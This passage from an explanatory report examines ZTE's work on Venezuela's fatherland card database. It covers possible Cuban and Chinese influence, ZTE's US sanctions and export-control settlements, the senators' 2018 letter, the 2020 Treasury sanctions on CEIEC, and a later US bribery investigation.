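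The choice of suppliers also supports this explanation. The government went first to Cuba and then to Soltein, whose platform held records of attendance at PSUV events before ZTE's developers began rebuilding the database. ZTE had supplied the QR codes by then, but nobody has shown that it suggested recording political activity. Su's statement that ZTE was "just developing our market" is self-serving, but it fits this sequence.

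The 2008 contract and the Cuban backgrounds of most of Soltein's directors suggest Cuban influence as well. Those backgrounds do not show that the directors were acting for the Cuban government in 2016, just as a sale by ZTE does not necessarily reflect Chinese policy.

### What the Venezuelans could have seen in 2008

Venezuela is unlikely to have copied social credit in 2008, because China had no working national system when the delegation arrived that April. Chinese government bodies drafted the first blueprints in 2007, according to MERICS, but the work was mostly about financial credit until around 2011. The State Council did not issue its national plan until 2014. Berwick's phrase "what would become" is consistent with this timeline, but readers can easily miss it.

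Shenzhen had another project that looks more like the fatherland card. CorpWatch's *China Enacting a High-Tech Plan to Track People*, a reprint of a New York Times report from August 2007, describes a residency card for the city's millions of migrants. The card's chip was to hold their work history, religion, police record, medical insurance status and reproductive history. An executive at China Public Security Technology, which provided the chip's software, said migrants without the card would be unable to live in Shenzhen or receive state benefits.

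Shenzhen issued new residency permit rules on 22 May 2008, about a month after the Venezuelans' visit. *Shenzhen's New Residency Permit and Its Impact on Migrants* (2008), by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, notes that permit holders could apply for subsidised housing and their children gained access to local schools. Like the fatherland card, the permit made access to public services depend on registration.

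ZTE did not supply the technology for this Chinese residency card, and there is no direct evidence that the Venezuelan delegation studied it. But the officials came to Shenzhen to learn about identity cards and could well have heard about such a large project. If they did, they may have been influenced by the idea of a residency card that controls access to services, rather than by social credit.

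By 2017, the timing no longer rules out the possibility that social credit influenced the card. China's national plan was three years old, cities were experimenting with scores, and ZTE could have brought ideas from China. However, Reuters documented technical work by ZTE rather than advice on what to record or reward, and the PSUV was using red points by the month ZTE's developers started work on the database.

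Research on other countries also suggests that supply and demand work together. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, found that countries were more likely to adopt China's public security platforms if they were strategically important to China or had high crime rates. Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem The Global Spread Of Its Tools* (2022) similarly argues that governments buy for their own reasons while Chinese promotion shapes what they adopt. In Venezuela, the Tascón list and Soltein's records make local demand the better explanation for the card's political use. China's contribution is clearer in the technology and money that helped the government run the system for millions of people. The export argument would be considerably stronger with evidence that ZTE or Chinese officials had proposed using the card to track party membership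 or turnout. The closest evidence so far is Daquin's recollection that ZTE presented voting records as something a government could track.

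## Did ZTE break US law, and what has Washington done?

No US agency has publicly accused ZTE of breaking the law through its work on the fatherland card. ZTE could still have broken it, because some US laws apply abroad. Export rules apply to American-made equipment anywhere in the world, so a Chinese company may need Washington's permission to ship a US-built storage unit to Caracas. Sanctions can apply to a foreign company that pays for a deal through a US bank. ZTE also had to meet the terms of its settlements with the US government, reached after it made illegal sales to other countries.

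### The penalties over Iran and North Korea

Between January 2010 and January 2016, ZTE shipped about $32 million of US goods to Iran without licences, according to the US Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*. It packed these goods in the same containers as its own equipment and left them off the customs forms. ZTE paused the trade after Reuters reported on it in March 2012, then resumed it during the US investigation. About 13 employees removed the new sales from ZTE's databases so that outside accountants would not find them.

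ZTE agreed to a deal on 7 March 2017 and pleaded guilty on 22 March to violating US sanctions on Iran, according to ICE's *ZTE Corporation pleads guilty in Dallas to violating US sanctions laws* (2017). The wider settlement also covered shipments to North Korea, according to the law firm Wiley's *ZTE Agrees to Pay up to $1.19 Billion for Violating U.S. Sanctions* (2017).

| Settlement | Department | Paid | Held back or suspended |
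|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Justice | $430,488,798 | None |
| March 2017 | Treasury | $100,871,266 | None |
| March 2017 | Commerce | $361,000,000 | $300,000,000 |
| June 2018 | Commerce | $1,000,000,000 | $400,000,000 |

The 2017 payments add up to $892,360,064. ZTE incurred the 2018 penalty by making false statements to the Commerce Department about disciplining 39 employees involved in the earlier violations. On 15 April 2018 the department banned ZTE from transactions in US exports for seven years. The ban cut off ZTE's supply of chips and software and forced it to halt major operations. President Trump, who was negotiating a trade deal with China, spoke up for the company. A new settlement took effect on 8 June, and Commerce lifted the ban on 13 July after ZTE placed $400 million in escrow, according to Crowell & Moring's *ZTE Back in Business as Commerce Department Lifts Denial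 Order* (2018).

The *Superseding Settlement Agreement* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, put ZTE on probation for ten years, until June 2028. ZTE had to replace its entire board, dismiss its senior leadership and pay for a compliance coordinator selected by the bureau. If ZTE breaks the terms, the bureau can take the $400 million and impose a new ten-year ban. Those terms were still in force in August 2026, according to ZTE's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026).

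### Did ZTE deal with a sanctioned person?

In November 2017 the Treasury sanctioned Cantv's president, Manuel Fernández, over the company's internet censorship. ZTE's developers had started work on the card database about four months earlier.

Sanctions on an individual freeze any property he has within reach of US law and bar Americans from dealing with him. They do not automatically extend to a company he manages but does not own, such as Cantv. To show a violation, investigators would therefore need a transaction that involved Fernández himself, such as a contract he signed after November 2017, and a connection to the United States, such as a dollar payment through an American bank. Reuters did not report either.

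Maduro signed the $70 million contract for the database and other projects. He too was under US sanctions by the time of the Reuters investigation, but he may well have signed before the Treasury imposed them on 31 July 2017. Reuters dates the contract only to shortly after the May hack.

In 2018, US legal experts told Reuters it was unclear whether ZTE and the card's other suppliers were violating the sanctions on Venezuelan leaders. The sanctions then were mainly meant to stop business with Maduro and other top officials, not ordinary trade with the country, according to the Reuters report, reprinted in the Taipei Times.

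The rules became much stricter on 5 August 2019, when Trump signed Executive Order 13884. It froze the Venezuelan government's property within US jurisdiction, including that of state-owned companies. After that, dealings with Cantv itself could break the rules if they passed through the United States without a licence, so it mattered less whether a deal also involved Fernández. The order did not make earlier deals illegal, so ZTE's server sale and the 2017 contracts fall under the earlier, narrower rules. Any later work for Cantv would fall under the order.

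### Did the Dell units need a licence?

One ZTE document describes the installation of Dell storage units for Cantv, though Dell said it knew of no such sale. To penalise ZTE over the units, the Commerce Department would have to show that ZTE shipped them to Venezuela, or had someone else do so, without a required licence.

It is harder to show that ZTE needed a licence. Almost any American equipment needs one to go to Iran, but Venezuela was under no comparable trade embargo in 2017, so the requirement depended on the type of equipment, the buyer and the intended use. A staff-training clause in the 2018 settlement lists Iran, North Korea, Syria, Sudan and Cuba as places where transfers of US goods are generally prohibited, but not Venezuela. An ordinary storage unit may have been legal to send, even for a database that recorded who had voted.

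ZTE could have committed an offence by buying or shipping even an ordinary Dell unit between 15 April and 13 July 2018, when it was banned from taking part in transactions involving US exports. Reuters places the installation after July 2017 but gives no exact date.

The question is reasonable because ZTE's conduct in Iran shows that the company could deliver American parts without the manufacturer selling to the final customer. That conduct is not evidence that ZTE hid a shipment to Venezuela. To settle the question, investigators would need the units' serial numbers, purchase records and shipping papers, none of which are public.

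### Did ZTE breach the 2018 settlement?

The settlement covers export controls, so it does not forbid ZTE to help a government monitor its citizens. ZTE's main obligation is to commit no further violations during the ten years of probation. An illegal shipment of Dell units could therefore breach the settlement, but only if ZTE made it after 8 June 2018. An earlier shipment would instead raise questions under the 2017 deals, which included three years of corporate probation.

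Sanctions violations could count as breaches as well, since ZTE must also comply with its 2017 settlement with the Treasury. ZTE could also commit a breach without making an illegal sale, for example by failing to keep its export records accessible from the United States or refusing an audit. The Bureau of Industry and Security can decide on its own, without a criminal trial, whether to take the $400 million in escrow.

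### The senators' letter

On 28 November 2018, two weeks after the Reuters report, Senators Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican, asked the Trump administration to investigate ZTE's work in Venezuela. Both had backed earlier measures against ZTE. They wrote to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, according to The Hill's *Bipartisan Senate duo asks White House to investigate ZTE's work in Venezuela*.

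The senators asked whether ZTE had worked with sanctioned Venezuelans, violated export controls by installing the Dell units, broken the terms of the 2018 settlement, or helped the Venezuelan government undermine democratic processes or human rights. US officials can sanction a foreign company for helping a government do the last of these even if the company has broken no export rule.

A Treasury spokesman said the department does not comment on "possible or pending investigations", according to Radio Farda's *U.S. Senators Ask White House To Probe ZTE Work In Venezuela*. The State and Commerce departments did not respond to Reuters. The news site The World later wrote that the Reuters story had prompted US government investigations, but no known official statement confirms this. None of the three departments is known to have published an answer to the letter. Rubio became secretary of state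 in January 2025.

In February 2019, Rubio, Van Hollen and five other senators also reintroduced a bill that would have made the Commerce Secretary certify regularly that ZTE was complying with the 2018 settlement, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rubio, Van Hollen, Colleagues Re-Introduce Bill to Enforce Commerce Deal* (2019). The bill did not become law.

In July 2020 the Democratic staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used Venezuela as a case study in *The New Big Brother*, a report on China's export of digital surveillance. The report helped maintain congressional attention to the subject, but its account of ZTE and the card draws on the Reuters investigation, so it should not count as a second source where it repeats Reuters.

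### Why did the Treasury sanction CEIEC and not ZTE?

On 30 November 2020 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned another of Cantv's Chinese suppliers, CEIEC, a state-owned electronics company. In *Treasury Sanctions CEIEC for Supporting the Illegitimate Maduro Regime's Efforts to Undermine Venezuelan Democracy*, the department accuses it of having supported the Venezuelan government's "malicious cyber efforts" since 2017. CEIEC had provided training, technical experts and software, including a commercial version of the Great Firewall, the system China uses to block and filter the internet.

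The Treasury also said Cantv had used its control of the network to block independent news sites and restrict social media on the day of a National Assembly leadership vote in January 2020. It added that in February 2019, Cantv had redirected visitors from an opposition website for humanitarian aid volunteers to a fake copy that collected their personal information.

The Treasury's announcement does not mention the fatherland card database, and it does not support claims that CEIEC also handles Venezuelan citizens' data. The fake website collected volunteers' personal data, but the Treasury attributed the site to Cantv and did not say that CEIEC had built it or held the data.

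Executive Order 13692, as amended, allowed the Treasury to sanction anyone who gave material support to actions that undermined Venezuelan democracy, so it did not have to prove that CEIEC had broken US law. The sanctions froze CEIEC's property in the United States and generally barred Americans from dealing with the company, after 45 days to wind down existing business.

The Treasury could have made a similar case against ZTE, whose servers and developers supported a database that officials used to check whether state employees had voted. ZTE denied any role in how Venezuela used the data, but that would not necessarily have protected it, because the order covers technological support as well as direct participation in repression.

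There is no public record of the Treasury sanctioning ZTE over Venezuela, and the department has not explained why it treated ZTE differently from CEIEC. The evidence against CEIEC may have been stronger, since blocking websites is an obvious use of filtering software, while a benefits database also has legitimate uses. ZTE's size may have mattered too. The 2018 ban had nearly shut down the company, and Trump had helped to reverse it during trade talks. Full sanctions would have reopened that dispute with China.

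### The bribery investigation

In December 2025, Reuters reported that the Justice Department was separately investigating whether ZTE had paid bribes for contracts in South America and elsewhere (*China's ZTE may pay more than US$1 billion to the US*, carried by The Standard). Two people familiar with the matter said investigators suspected bribery in deals ZTE had struck in South America, and one of them pointed to Venezuela.

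Neither source mentioned the fatherland card. Reuters did not identify the suspect contracts, and ZTE had other business in Venezuela, including emergency response centres and work on Cantv's networks. According to one source, the most recent bribery-related act that investigators had found took place in 2018. ZTE was working on the card that year, but the timing does not show that the act involved the card.

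The investigation concerns the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits giving anything of value to foreign officials to win business. Prosecutors would have to show that there was a corrupt payment or offer and that it falls under US jurisdiction. ZTE's shares are listed in Shenzhen and Hong Kong, so prosecutors could not rely on a New York listing, as they have with some other foreign companies. They might instead cite an act by ZTE's staff or agents on US territory.

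The sources expected a settlement of more than $1 billion, and one thought it could reach $2 billion or more. ZTE earned $1.16 billion in profit in 2024. The sources said any deal would need the Chinese government's approval. One said the Commerce Department was reviewing the same facts and examining whether ZTE had violated the 2018 settlement. If it had, the bribery case could lead to an export ban, which the senators' letter did not bring about.

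On 11 December, ZTE confirmed in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2025) that it was in contact with the Justice Department. It said it opposed all forms of corruption and would "resolutely defend its rights and interests". On 21 August 2026 it reported "no material progress". The notes on possible liabilities it published that day covered the 2018 settlement but no penalty over Venezuela.

### A condition for lifting sanctions

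In their July 2026 memo to a congressional human rights commission, Puyosa and Azpúrua proposed using US sanctions to change the system itself, rather than to punish a supplier. They asked that sanctions relief depend on Venezuela dismantling its surveillance system.

This would put pressure on the people who decide what the Patria System records. Penalising ZTE could cost the company a lot of money without removing any voting records from the database. But closing the platform, which also pays benefits, could leave poor households without money. Washington would probably have to ask for something narrower, such as deleting the political records and letting outside inspectors check that officials had not kept a copy.
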